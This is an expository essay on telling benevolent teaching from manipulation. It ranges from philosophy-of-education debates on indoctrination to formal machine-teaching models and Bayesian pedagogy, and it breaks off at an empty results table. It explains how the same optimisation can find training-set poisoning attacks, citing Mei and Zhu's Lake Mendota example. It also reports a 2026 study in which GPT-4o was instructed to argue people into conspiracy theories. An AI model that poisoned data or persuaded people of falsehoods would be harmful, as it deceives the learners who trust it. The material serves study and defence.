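# Criteria for telling benevolent teaching from manipulation of a learner's beliefs

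## The question and its vocabulary

Teachers and manipulators both choose what a learner sees in order to change what the learner believes. Philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about how to tell the two apart, at first in debates about indoctrination in schools and later in debates about manipulation in general. Computer scientists and psychologists have since built formal models of teaching that explicitly calculate which examples to show, and these models make some of the old proposals precise enough to test.

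A farmer wonders whether a new fertiliser works. Nearby are ten plots treated with it, each next to an untreated plot. A county adviser, who has nothing to sell and only wants the farmer to know the truth, picks four of the ten at random and shows them to the farmer. All four have outgrown the untreated plots beside them. On another day, a salesman shows four plots to a second farmer. He has already looked at all ten, found that the treated plot did better in six cases and worse in four, and chosen four of the six. By coincidence, they are the same four the adviser picked. Both farmers see the same plants, hear the same true sentences, and go home fairly convinced.

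Most people would say that the salesman manipulated his farmer and the adviser did not, though nothing in the lesson itself separates the two. The difference might lie in what each guide wanted, in his teaching policy (the rule by which he picked the plots), or in how the farmer would react to learning that rule. Real schools raise the same difficulty. *Indoctrination and other pedagogical faults* points out that people who accused Soviet schools of indoctrination would have seen much the same there as at home, except that Soviet pupils had classes in Marxism-Leninism instead of civics and religious education. Soviet commentators made the same charge in return.

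### How far the plots should move the farmer

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far evidence should shift a belief. It starts from a *prior*, the probability that the farmer gives to a hypothesis before seeing any plots; say 0.5, an even chance that the fertiliser works. The *likelihood* is the probability of seeing what the farmer saw if the hypothesis is true. Suppose that with a working fertiliser a treated plot outgrows its neighbour 80 per cent of the time, and that with a useless one it still comes out ahead half the time, by luck. Four wins out of four then have a likelihood of 0.8⁴, about 0.41, if the fertiliser works, and of 0.5⁴, about 0.06, if it does not. The *posterior* is the probability after the evidence. To get it, multiply the prior of the hypothesis by its likelihood and divide by the sum of the same products for all the hypotheses:

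P(works | four wins) = (0.5 × 0.41) / (0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.87

A farmer who assumes the four plots are a random sample therefore goes from 50 to 87 per cent confidence that the fertiliser works. But the relevant likelihood is the probability of *being shown* four winners, which depends on how the guide chooses the plots. A salesman who shows four winners whenever the ten plots contain that many will be able to do so with probability 0.999 if the fertiliser works and 0.83 if it is useless. A farmer who knew this would go from 50 to only about 55 per cent. What a learner takes for granted about how the teacher chose the examples is the learner's *sampling assumption*, and the salesman benefits when the farmer's assumption is wrong.

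The full record of ten plots, with six wins and four losses, counts against the fertiliser and would lower the farmer's confidence in it to 30 per cent. The adviser's farmer ends up just as far from that figure as the salesman's, because the adviser's draw happened to produce four winners, which has a one-in-fourteen chance. So the salesman's fault cannot simply be that his farmer ended up further from what the full record supports.

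### Neighbouring concepts

*Teaching*, in the broad sense, means choosing examples, demonstrations, explanations or arguments (the lesson) to bring a learner to some belief (the target belief), as a salesman does. A narrower definition covers only practice that respects the learner's independent judgment, but it assumes the distinction between teaching and manipulation that we need a criterion to draw.

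*Rational persuasion* changes a belief by offering good reasons for it. *Benign Manipulation in Education* (2022), a doctoral thesis by the working teacher Magen Inon, calls this ideal reasoning and adds that the reasons must not arise from the influencer's own actions. "Study, and you will have a better chance at the university you want" can meet this condition. "Study, or I will keep you in" is *coercion*, because the teacher creates the reason by making the threat. Writers disagree about where coercion begins. The philosopher Allen Wood requires a threat that leaves only one option reasonably acceptable, while the education researchers Horner and McIntosh include criticism and reprimands. Inon wonders whether a bad grade would then count too. The dispute matters less for beliefs than for actions, because a death threat gives someone an excellent reason to act as if he believed in God but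 no reason to believe.

*Deception* is the deliberate attempt to give someone a false belief, and it does not require a lie. In one of Inon's cases, a student asks his teacher whether he will do well in an exam. She expects him to do badly, but she replies by truthfully reminding him of the one good grade he ever got.

*Manipulation* is harder to define. Authors usually start by placing it between rational persuasion and coercion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists influences in that range that few people would call manipulative, such as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, or dressing up for a job interview. To narrow the definition, some theories describe manipulation as bypassing reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. Authors also disagree about how manipulation relates to deception. The political theorist Robert Goodin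 thought all manipulation was deceptive, though peer pressure seems to involve no trickery. Others treat deception as one kind of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman denies that any single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and Inon likewise settles for a family resemblance among cases.

*Indoctrination* used to be a neutral word. In *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, Lang (2007) writes that a 1901 dictionary still defined it as instruction or formal teaching, and that it became pejorative with the rise of John Dewey's Progressive education movement, which objected to implanting ideas in children. In *Indoctrination and the Aims of Democratic Political Education*, Moilanen and Huttunen (2025) use it for unethical influence in teaching situations, which is roughly the current sense. Indoctrination overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same thing. An indoctrinator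 can use threats or good arguments, and typically aims at or brings about a closed mind, whereas a single manipulative remark may leave the mind as open as before.

### Content, method, intention, consequences

By the 1960s most philosophers of education assumed that indoctrination was bad and argued about what made it bad. *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination* (Huttunen, 2016) recounts how Ivan Snook, who edited many of the contributions as *Concepts of Indoctrination* (1972), sorted the proposed criteria into four classes. The four standard headings are content, method, intention and consequences. Each roughly corresponds to a criterion that people now apply to manipulation.

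In Lang's history of the debate, John Wilson first argued for *content* as the criterion in 1964, asking whether the beliefs a teacher inculcates are rational, and Antony Flew applied this test to Catholic schools. R. M. Hare replied that the test presupposes a right doctrine and a teacher who knows what it is. Thomas Green thought a teacher could indoctrinate students with the truth, though they would not know it was true. A more recent version counts teaching any ideology as indoctrination. Ranalli objects in *Indoctrination* that this would include ordinary civic education, which promotes democracy. Anyone who restricts the charge to *false* ideologies has to say which those are. The corresponding question about manipulation is whether the target belief is true.

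Defenders of a *method* criterion look at how the learner acquires the belief. Ben Spiecker's list of suspect methods includes appealing to an absolute authority and hiding relevant evidence, and the second fits the salesman rather well. Hare pointed out, however, that children learn their multiplication tables by uncritical drill and that nobody calls this indoctrination. The criterion can also miss indoctrination, because religious and political indoctrinators often teach standard arguments for the doctrine and rebuttals to the usual objections, so that their students can reason about it fluently. In the terms of the manipulation debate, the issue is whether the influence works through the learner's reasoning.

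Snook himself favoured *intention*, defining indoctrination as teaching "with the intention that the pupil or pupils believe p regardless of the evidence". Casement (1983) argued in *Another Look At Indoctrination* that attempts to make intention a necessary feature fail, and that the whole debate had overlooked the learner's experience. Moilanen and Huttunen add that schools can indoctrinate through their structure without anyone intending it. The nearest modern counterpart to the intention criterion is what the teacher stands to gain. Gains are easier to observe than intentions, but the two differ, since a zealot may want pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence and gain nothing by it.

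The *consequences* criterion concerns how teaching leaves the learner. For Green, indoctrination succeeds when people wrongly think they hold their beliefs on evidence. Others speak of dogmatism, the habit of dismissing relevant challenges. Ranalli tests this on a pupil who learns that the Earth is round and dismisses flat-earth arguments without hearing them. The pupil is dogmatic, but it is hard to see the harm. Two modern criteria derive loosely from the consequences criterion. One is whether the learner would endorse the way the belief came about, which also meets Casement's complaint. The other is whether the learner could reach the belief without the teacher.

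Lang himself doubts that the four classes describe anything that already existed. He sees them as helping to construct one ideal, the rationally autonomous individual of liberal philosophy, and cites Luise and David McCarty, who regard the boundary between teaching and indoctrination as an abstract line that does not exist until somebody draws it. This may well be right as history, but the line can still be useful, since people draw lines for good purposes as well as bad ones. Anyone who uses a criterion of this kind does, however, need to give a reason for protecting the learner's autonomy rather than, say, the community's hold on its traditions.

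### Classifying and condemning

The Stanford Encyclopedia separates two questions that people tend to confuse: which influences are manipulative (the identification question), and whether, when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). A careless answer to one can distort the answer to the other. For example, someone who defines manipulation as every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must condemn every noncoercive influence except giving people reasons.

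Several positions fall between "always wrong" and "never wrong as such". Manipulation might be wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. Or it might be wrong only *prima facie*, meaning that it is presumed wrong, but in cases where the presumption fails (bluffing at poker, perhaps) it doesn't count against the act at all.

Cases in which the manipulator means well pull the two questions apart. Suppose that the farmer has a sister who has read large trials from other regions and has good grounds for thinking that the fertiliser works. He distrusts anything in print and is losing money. So she looks over the ten plots and shows him four winners, exactly as the salesman would. Inon calls this *benign manipulation*: an intentional influence on another person's beliefs, desires, emotions or behaviour that is neither coercion nor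 ideal reasoning, and that the manipulator has good reasons to believe will benefit the other person. Sincerity is not enough. Jehovah's Witness parents who deceive their child to prevent a life-saving blood transfusion believe that they are doing the child good, but they lack good reasons for believing it. (Other authors use the phrase more loosely. Patricia Greenspan's example is Tom Sawyer getting his friends to whitewash his fence, which is benign only in that it does no harm.)

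Inon came to the subject through his first teaching job, where he kept telling students he was sure they could do things when he was not, and felt more like a salesman than an educator. He nevertheless concludes that manipulation is not wrong even *prima facie*, and that much benign manipulation needs no excuse. Many people's intuitions are less permissive. If harm to the target were the only thing wrong with manipulation, the sister's trick would not be wrong at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most people find this implausible. It seems at least regrettable that she did not find an honest way to convince him.

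We can describe what she did without settling any of this. Wood recommends using "manipulation" in a morally neutral sense, so that the word picks out facts about a situation that can then serve as grounds for approving or condemning it. Inon observes that on the moralised usage, the same technique counts as manipulation only when it is wrong. The neutral usage departs from ordinary speech, where "manipulative" is an accusation, but it lets us classify the sister and the salesman together without deciding whether they deserve the same blame.

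### What a criterion has to do

A usable criterion has to classify the clear cases correctly, counting the salesman as manipulative but not the adviser or the teacher who drills multiplication tables. It should also settle cases where intuitions are unclear, as they may be about the sister. A proposal can fail here by being too vague to apply. For example, if manipulation is defined as non-rational influence, and "rational" is broad enough to include some appeals to emotion, one still has to say which appeals those are, and that is close to the original question.

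The verdict should rest on something a person can observe or compute. Intentions are hard to observe directly, and Hare thought a teacher's methods were the clue to them. A teaching policy is easier to check, because anyone with the results of all ten plots and a record of several of the salesman's tours could estimate how he picks plots.

Some philosophers doubt that criteria of this sort settle the disputes people actually have. Sonia Maria Pavel gives the most recent statement of this doubt in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (January 2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. She begins with the walls of a primary-school classroom. A national flag or "In God We Trust" invites a charge of indoctrination, but a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here" drew the same charge, and a teacher in Idaho had to take it down. Bare walls shape children too. She argues that asking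 whether a poster bypasses the rational capacities of seven-year-olds does not help, because the school is still trying to develop those capacities. University students reason better, but one semester of political philosophy does not equip them to judge whether Marx belonged on the syllabus. Examining a student's whole upbringing does not help either, because the examiner will probably be less suspicious of a closed-minded attachment to liberty than of one to a religious doctrine, which is a judgment about content. Pavel concludes that any definition of indoctrination will include processes that no education can do without, and that talk of indoctrination lets people avoid arguing about what schools should teach.

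Her argument is strongest for the cases she aims it at, young children and choices of topic and value. A syllabus has no full record, like the ten plots, against which to measure what the professor left out. Her argument is weaker when the learner can already reason and there is evidence bearing on the question. Every teacher must select something, but that does not make all selections equally acceptable, even when they omit the same amount, as the adviser and the salesman did when each left out six plots. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point with an analogy from the debate over nudges. Everyone on a packed subway car bumps into other people, but that does not excuse a passenger who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

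## Formal models of a teacher choosing what to show

A geologist teaching a student to tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart has to choose specimens and let the student work out the categories from them, because she cannot transfer the ability directly. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use this case to introduce *machine teaching*, the part of computer science that treats the choice of examples as an optimisation problem. The teacher has a target belief in mind and knows the student's learning rule, the procedure the student uses to turn a lesson into a belief. She then searches for the lesson that will bring the student to the target with the least effort.

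### Two examples in place of a thousand

Suppose a substance melts somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and a learner wants to find the melting point to within a tenth of a degree. Each example consists of a temperature and the word "solid" or "liquid". If the temperatures are random, the learner needs roughly a thousand examples to get one just below the melting point and another just above it. A learner who can choose the temperatures will start with 50 degrees, then try 25 or 75, and keep halving the interval, which takes about ten examples. A teacher who knows that the substance melts at 30 degrees needs only two examples, solid at 29.95 and liquid at 30.05. Zhu and colleagues give the same three figures for a threshold on a line from 0 to 1 with a permitted error of 0.001. Ten times the accuracy would take ten times as many random examples, or three or four more examples chosen by the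 learner, while the teacher would still need two, placed closer together.

The computer scientist Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, wrote the general problem as follows:

minimise over D: loss(f_D, θ*) + effort(D)

Here θ* is the target, D is a lesson, and f_D is the state of the learner after the lesson. To score a candidate lesson, the teacher runs the learning rule on it to predict what the learner will believe, measures how far that belief is from the target, and adds the effort of preparing, delivering and absorbing the lesson. The best lesson has the lowest total. Finding it can be very hard, because the number of candidate lessons grows very quickly with their length. The teacher also has to know a great deal about the learner. Zhu calls his teacher "almost omnipotent", and suggests that a more realistic one could estimate the learner's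 state by testing the learner.

The effort term can change which examples the teacher shows as well as how many. In one of Zhu's variations, the learner has poor perception, as a child or robot might, and finds two examples harder to learn from the more alike they are. If the effort is a constant c divided by the gap between the examples, the total is lowest when the gap is c. The teacher therefore moves the examples apart and accepts a less exact result.

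For a learner who follows Bayes' rule, Zhu measures the loss by −log P(θ* | D). This is zero when the learner is certain of the target, and it grows without limit as the learner's probability for the target falls towards zero. With a fixed cost c for each example, the teacher minimises

−log P(θ* | D) + c × (number of examples)

### Accurate lessons and accurate beliefs

A teacher with a true target should often show an unrepresentative sample. To restate Zhu's numerical example with marbles, suppose a bag is 10 per cent red, 30 per cent green and 60 per cent blue, and the learner's prior is equivalent to having already seen six red marbles, three green and one blue. If examples carry no penalty, the teacher can overwhelm this prior with thousands of marbles in nearly the right proportions, which Zhu calls brute-force teaching. If each marble carries a penalty of 0.3, the best lesson has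 ten marbles: no red, two green and eight blue. It scores 2.65 on Zhu's total, where lower is better, against 4.51 for the representative lesson of one red, three green and six blue. The skewed lesson leaves the learner expecting 45 per cent blue, whereas the representative one would leave him at 35. The teacher overstates the blue because the learner started out expecting too little of it.

A false example can also lead a learner to the correct answer. Some statistical learners shrink every estimate towards zero as a precaution against noise. Suppose such a learner is estimating how much y increases for each unit of x, and the true answer is 1. In a case from Zhu and colleagues, one accurate example (x = 1, y = 1) would produce an estimate of only one half, while the false example (x = 1, y = 2) would produce exactly 1. They distinguish an honest teacher, who may attach only correct labels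 to examples, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label, and remark that in education lying "may raise ethical questions".

True examples can also produce a false belief, but how easily depends on the learner. A teacher who wants the learner to think that the substance melts at 60 degrees can truthfully report that it is solid at 29 and liquid at 91. A learner who guesses the midpoint will answer 60. A more careful learner will conclude only that the melting point lies between 29 and 91, which is correct but uninformative. No true label can rule out the true melting point, so a teacher who gives only true labels can mislead only a learner who guesses beyond the evidence. Noisy evidence makes it easier for such a teacher to mislead, as with the fertiliser salesman's four real plots.

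### Teachers who favour informative examples

Machine teaching looks for the single best lesson. Cognitive scientists who study human teaching usually want to predict which lessons people will actually give, and people do not always find the best one. *Bayesian pedagogy* therefore gives each possible lesson a probability. In the notation of Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, d is the lesson and h the hypothesis that the teacher wants to convey:

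P_teacher(d | h) = P_learner(h | d)^α / Σ P_learner(h | d′)^α

The sum over all the lessons d′ that the teacher could have given only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the formula amounts to P(d | h) ∝ P(h | d)^α. The teacher works out how probable the learner would find h after each lesson and favours the lessons that would make this probability higher. The exponent α sets how strongly she favours them. At α = 0 she picks at random. At α = 1 she is twice as likely to give a lesson that would leave the learner's probability for h at 0.8 as one that would leave it at 0.4. As α grows without limit, she gives only the lesson that would make it highest.

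Ho and colleagues illustrate this with the concept of even numbers. A teacher could show 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Both sequences would be equally likely if the numbers were drawn at random, with replacement, from a finite list of even numbers. But a beginner who sees 2 three times will probably think that the concept is "the number 2". Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, "the number 2" and "even numbers up to 1,000", and initially finds them equally likely. Three 2s are certain under the first hypothesis and have a chance of 1 in 125 million under the second, so the learner almost entirely rejects the right answer. Seeing 18 and 202, which are impossible under the first hypothesis, makes the learner certain of the second, which shows that good examples have to exclude rival concepts as well as fit the right one.

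People seem to teach this way. Ho and colleagues had 60 online participants move through a grid with three possible goals and told half of them to show a partner where the reward was. Those participants took routes that distinguished the right goal from the others in an average of 1.82 out of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for participants who were only trying to reach the goal. In a second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others took away points. Demonstrators went out of their way to walk over the safe colours and even looped back and forth between them, which did not help them cross the grid. In both experiments, demonstrators earned a bonus when their partner did well, so the payment scheme aligned the teacher's interests with the learner's.

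So far the learner has taken the examples at face value. If he knows that a helpful teacher picked them, he can put the teacher's formula into his own application of Bayes' rule:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

When the teacher and learner each reason about the other, the lesson can be even shorter. Zhu points out that a single example placed exactly at a threshold may be enough, if the learner realises that nobody would choose that point unless it marked the boundary. In the extreme case, the two agree on a code in advance, and the "example" encodes the answer. Computer scientists call this *collusion*, and Zhu excludes it from his model. A coded lesson is closer to testimony than to evidence, because the learner can rely only on trust in the sender.

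A learner who relies on the teacher's intentions takes a risk, because the learner's formula is correct only if the teacher chooses the way the learner supposes. Most work on machine teaching avoids this problem by assuming an oblivious learner, who doesn't know that anyone selected the lesson and treats it as a random sample.

### Planning ahead without seeing the learner's mind

A classroom teacher gives a series of lessons and cannot directly observe what the learner believes. The standard model for this is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which describes a series of choices by someone who is uncertain about the state of the thing she is acting on. In teaching, the hidden state is what the learner believes and how he learns. The actions are lessons and questions, the observations are the learner's answers, and the teacher tries to minimize the time spent and the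 error remaining. She assigns a probability to each state the learner might be in and revises these probabilities after every answer. A quiz question that teaches nothing may be her best next action, because she can use the answer to choose the next lesson.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how a teacher plans a sequence of rewards and punishments. The learner is a simulated dog on a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end, and the teacher trains it to step right from every tile. The dog starts next to its home, so if it goes straight in, it never visits the far tiles or learns what to do there. The best policy first trains the dog to walk left, away from home, and then reverses the training. This policy takes 11 steps on average. The model assumes that the teacher can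 see the dog's internal state. If that state is hidden, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

*Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) models a teacher that must infer the learner's hidden state. The simulated teacher watches a learner move through a simple grid and infers from its path what it is looking for and how far it can see. It then picks the demonstration with the best expected result for that learner, after subtracting a penalty for showing it. Learners did better with this teacher than with one that ignored their differences. However, the teacher gives only one demonstration and does not plan beyond it.

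The dog example shows why it is hard to judge teaching by the beliefs it produces. Halfway through the teaching, a competent teacher with an honest goal has deliberately taught the learner the opposite of the truth. Human teachers do something milder when they present a simplified theory that they intend to correct the following year. A test of whether the learner's beliefs are true has to specify *when* they should be true, and a learner who leaves before the correction is worse off than one who stays.

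### The same search with a different target

Nothing in these formulas refers to benevolence. Zhu defines θ* as the true state of the world, but the search for a lesson does not use that fact. If someone replaces θ* with a falsehood, the same procedure finds the lesson that instils the falsehood with the least effort. Zhu notes in his introduction that the teacher may be an adversary who misleads a machine with "poisonous training examples". Grislain and colleagues do give their teacher a benevolent aim, maximising the learner's own reward, but they chose that objective and could have used the teacher's reward instead. Zhu and colleagues treat whether the teacher is a friend or a foe as one dimension along which applications differ, with personalised education at one end and training-set poisoning at the other.

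Poisoning means tampering with the data from which a machine learns. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, worked out how to do it as efficiently as possible, with the eventual aim of designing defences. They note a "direct mapping from teacher to attacker". The attacker picks a new training set D to replace the original D₀ and minimises

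risk(θ_D) + effort(D, D₀)

where θ_D is what the machine learns from D, and the risk measures how far this falls short of what the attacker wants. In one demonstration the machine fits a straight line to the number of days per year on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. The real data slope downwards by about one day per decade, a sign of warming, and the fictitious attacker wants to hide the trend. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack adjusts every year's figure. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack leaves a hundred of the 101 figures alone and alters the last one drastically. Both attacks produce a flat line. Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders who know the likely form of an attack can check the most exposed data first, such as the extreme points in the second case.

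Zhu's effort term penalizes each example the teacher uses, whereas the attacker's penalizes changes to the original data, partly because large changes are easier to detect. A preference for small changes is weak evidence of manipulation, since an editor correcting a textbook might share it to save on printing. A preference for changes that the learner *will not notice* is stronger evidence, because it implies that the plan depends on the learner's ignorance. However, someone who saw only the equation could not tell why the attacker included the term. The terminology is not a reliable guide either, since Chuang and colleagues at one point use "attack cost" for the cost to a teacher who is helping a cartoon dog find its way home.

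### Helpful and confusing pictures

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested both helpful and confusing examples on human learners. They wanted to help people predict how an image-recognition system would label a picture by showing them other pictures from its training data. A second model stood in for the human viewer and estimated how likely a set of examples was to lead that viewer to the system's label. They counted examples as helpful if this probability was above 0.8 and unhelpful if it was below 0.2, which in effect meant maximising the probability to select helpful examples and minimising it to select confusing ones.

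In a preference study, participants saw a picture, the system's label for it and two pairs of example pictures, and said which pair they thought had influenced the system more. One group of 37 people chose the helpful pair over a random one 53 per cent of the time, and a second group of 37 chose it over an unhelpful one 64 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Both results are statistically reliable, but the first effect is very small. Because the question was about influence on the system, the answers indicate how well people recognise helpful examples, not how much they learn from them. The results are rather discouraging for learners who hope to protect themselves by inspecting the examples they are shown, since the second group chose the unhelpful pair more than a third of the time.

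The main experiment tested how well 631 participants could predict the system's labels. When participants saw examples, higher calculated helpfulness went with better predictions on pictures that the system had labelled correctly, but made no measurable difference on pictures that it had labelled incorrectly. Most people recognise a barn and expect the system to label it correctly, and a few well-chosen pictures did not persuade them that it would choose "flagpole". Yang and colleagues conclude that incorrect judgements are harder to teach, at least in this setting. Participants' existing knowledge of barns presumably protected them from being persuaded, and a learner who is new to a subject would have less of this protection.

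### Ten patient records

A medical version of the farmer's problem is symmetrical and makes the arithmetic simpler. A treatment succeeds in either 70 per cent or 30 per cent of patients, and the learner considers the two rates equally likely. The teacher holds the records of ten patients and shows the learner three of them, all successes. A learner who assumes that the teacher picked the three at random applies Bayes' rule and gets

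P(70% | three successes) = (0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.927

The learner has moved from 0.50 to 0.927 in favour of the higher success rate. The teacher might be holding either File A, which contains seven successes and three failures, or File B, which contains three successes and seven failures. Seeing all ten records would take the learner to 0.967 with File A and to 0.033 with File B, but the teacher can give the same lesson of three successes from either file. A random draw of three records would produce that lesson 29 per cent of the time from File A and less than 1 per cent of the time from File B, so if the file is B, the teacher almost certainly selected the records on purpose.

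Three successes are also what machine teaching would recommend. Let the target be the 70 per cent hypothesis and let each record cost 0.05. Failures only push the learner the wrong way, so the teacher shows successes and has to decide how many:

| Successes shown | Learner's probability for 70% | Remaining error (−log) | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.00 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.05 | 0.407 |
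| 2 | 0.845 | 0.169 | 0.10 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.076 | 0.15 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.20 | 0.233 |

A fourth success would improve the learner's belief by less than it costs to show, and File B doesn't contain one anyway. If a record cost more than about 0.34, the teacher would do best to show nothing. Zhu found the same possibility in a similar problem with two candidate hypotheses. The table is the same for both files because the total depends only on the records shown, not on the seven withheld.

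Bayesian pedagogy gives a weaker version of this result. A lesson of three records can contain three, two, one or no successes, which would leave the learner's belief at 0.927, 0.70, 0.30 or 0.073 respectively. A teacher who chooses among these four lessons shows three successes 46 per cent of the time with α = 1 and 80 per cent of the time with α = 5.

The learner's trust matters more than the exact value of α. Suppose he believes that the teacher knows the true success rate, wants him to know it too, and chooses with α = 2. Three successes then raise his probability that the treatment usually works to 0.994 instead of 0.927, because such a teacher would hardly ever show three successes for a treatment that usually fails. This belief about the teacher helps the learner if it is right, but it makes the deception more effective if the teacher holds File B and wants to sell the treatment.

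But cherry-picking cannot be all that is wrong with what the seller does, because an honest teacher can be just as selective. Given File B, she would set the 30 per cent hypothesis as her target and, using the same calculation, show three failures. Her teaching policy differs from the seller's in that her choice of records depends on what the whole file supports, while the seller shows three successes from either file.

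### Where the criteria enter

Each criterion for telling teaching from manipulation limits a different part of this model. A requirement of *truth* limits the target. Under it, a teacher could aim at the 70 per cent hypothesis only if the treatment works that often, or perhaps only if her file supports the claim. The optimisation works for any target, so this requirement has to be added separately.

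A requirement that influence should work through the learner's *reasoning* concerns the learning rule. Guessing the midpoint for the melting point is a poor rule, and a teacher who exploits it is exploiting a weakness. The learner who reaches 0.927 is harder to classify, because his arithmetic is correct but his sampling assumption is wrong. The verdict on the seller depends heavily on whether that assumption counts as part of the learner's reasoning.

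*Endorsement* depends on how the learner regards the teaching policy. In most of these models he has no view of it, because he does not know that anyone selected the lesson. To test whether he would accept the policy if he knew of it, the model needs a second stage in which he learns how the teacher chose the records and may revise the 0.927.

The objective should include the teacher's incentives. Zhu's includes only the learner's distance from the target and the effort of teaching, which leaves open why the teacher wants that target. A commission on each sale would give the teacher a reason, as would the bonus that Ho and colleagues paid to demonstrators whose partners did well.

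The models have least to offer on the learner's *independence*, meaning what he can do once the lesson is over. In Chuang and colleagues' model, the process stops as soon as the dog has learned the target behaviour, and in Zhu's it ends when the learner has absorbed the lesson. A fuller model would include whether the learner can ask for the other seven records or find ten patients of his own, and how much the belief he was taught differs from the one he would form after doing so.

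## Is the belief true?

A teacher can search for the lesson that takes the least effort just as well when the target belief is false, so the obvious way to make her benevolent is to restrict which targets she may choose. The restriction comes in three strengths. The *truth version* requires only that the target be true. The *evidence version* requires that the evidence adequately support the target, even if it turns out to be false. The *accuracy version* covers everything the learner comes to believe because of the lesson, and requires that these beliefs, taken together, be closer to the facts than what the learner believed before.

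The three successes from the ten patient records lead the learner to assign a probability of 0.927 to the higher of the two possible success rates. If the file is a good guide to the treatment, this lesson passes the truth version when it comes from File A, which has seven successes, and fails when it comes from File B, which has three. The truth version can therefore distinguish two lessons that look identical. But even with File A, there is a one-in-thirty chance that the treatment is the poor one and had a lucky run, in which case an honest teacher fails the truth version. A seller with File B has the same chance of passing it.

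The evidence version removes this element of luck. Together, the ten records give the higher success rate a probability of 0.967 in File A and 0.033 in File B, so the lesson passes with File A and fails with File B, whatever the treatment's real success rate. But this version needs a threshold for how strong the evidence must be. A regulator who wanted 99 per cent certainty before anyone called the treatment effective would not accept File A as sufficient, and would tell the teacher to say only that the treatment probably works.

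The accuracy version can be applied to the number of successes the learner expects in the whole file. Before the lesson he expects five. Afterwards, because he takes the three records for a random draw, he expects 4.7 more among the other seven, or 7.7 in all. With File A his error shrinks from 2 to 0.7, and with File B it grows from 2 to 4.7. The verdicts are the same as before, but the File A lesson now makes some of his beliefs less accurate. His estimate for the seven unseen records gets slightly worse, going from 3.5 to 4.7 when the answer is 4, and if the teacher picked the successes on purpose, he is also wrong about how she chose them. Anyone who uses the accuracy version has to decide how much such errors count against a gain on the main question.

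### The epistemic criterion

Philosophers of education have discussed the evidence version most fully in a debate about *directive teaching*, which is teaching intended to persuade pupils that a claim is true, or that it is false. Michael Hand proposed in 2008 that teachers should decide when to do this by an *epistemic criterion*. As Tillson (2017) summarises it in *When to teach for belief*, teachers must teach a known truth as true when its truth is the subject of the lesson, and must disabuse pupils of known falsehoods. If a claim is a live possibility but nobody knows whether it is true, they should teach it as possible and let pupils make up their own minds.

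Hand wrote his criterion to tell schoolteachers what to endorse, not to define manipulation. The half that bans persuading pupils of claims that the evidence leaves open also applies to manipulation. The other half does not, because a teacher who never mentions that smoking causes cancer may be failing in a duty but has not manipulated anyone.

Hand defends the ban by arguing that if the evidence does not settle a question, a teacher who settles it for her pupils must have used something other than the evidence, and that this is indoctrination. (He makes an exception where pupils regard her as an authority on the matter.) Tillson objects that evidence can be strong enough to make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. Hand himself thinks that reasonable people disagree about many religious claims, so some of them presumably believe on the basis of reasons, and a teacher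 could simply pass those reasons on.

Hand also argues that teachers who stay neutral about well-supported claims give pupils the idea that they should decide what to believe by agreement rather than evidence. Warnick and Smith reply that a maths teacher who sets a problem and withholds the answer doesn't give pupils that idea, because they assume they are meant to work it out. Tillson accepts the reply and bases his own defence on the harm that error can cause. He calls a proposition *momentous* if people are likely to suffer when they lack the correct belief about it. In his imagined example, only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. When a smoker with lung cancer asks why nobody told him, his doctor answers, "you never asked". Tillson thinks that letting pupils leave with the wrong belief about claims of this kind is immoral as well as bad teaching.

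Tillson argues that teaching an open question as settled is harmful because it makes pupils more confident than they should be. A teacher should not present the claim that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs in the same way as the claim that dinosaurs existed. He makes a similar complaint about the "soft-directive" teaching that Warnick and Smith recommend, in which the teacher argues openly for a view while inviting disagreement. If she does this for every topic, he argues, pupils will be equally sure of both claims about dinosaurs.

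In the medical example, a learner who trusts the teacher to choose helpfully becomes overconfident. His confidence rises to 0.994, which implies a chance of error well under one in a hundred, although on the evidence in File A that chance is one in thirty. His belief is probably true and well supported, but on Tillson's account the teacher should still temper it.

### True statements and false beliefs

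Checking each of the teacher's statements would be a convenient way to enforce the criterion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well this would work. It reports three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,724 participants. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. Participants then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had randomly instructed to argue either for or against the theory. A second AI system with web access checked the theories themselves and rated 91 per cent of them false, so the chatbot that argued for a theory was nearly always teaching a falsehood.

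| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
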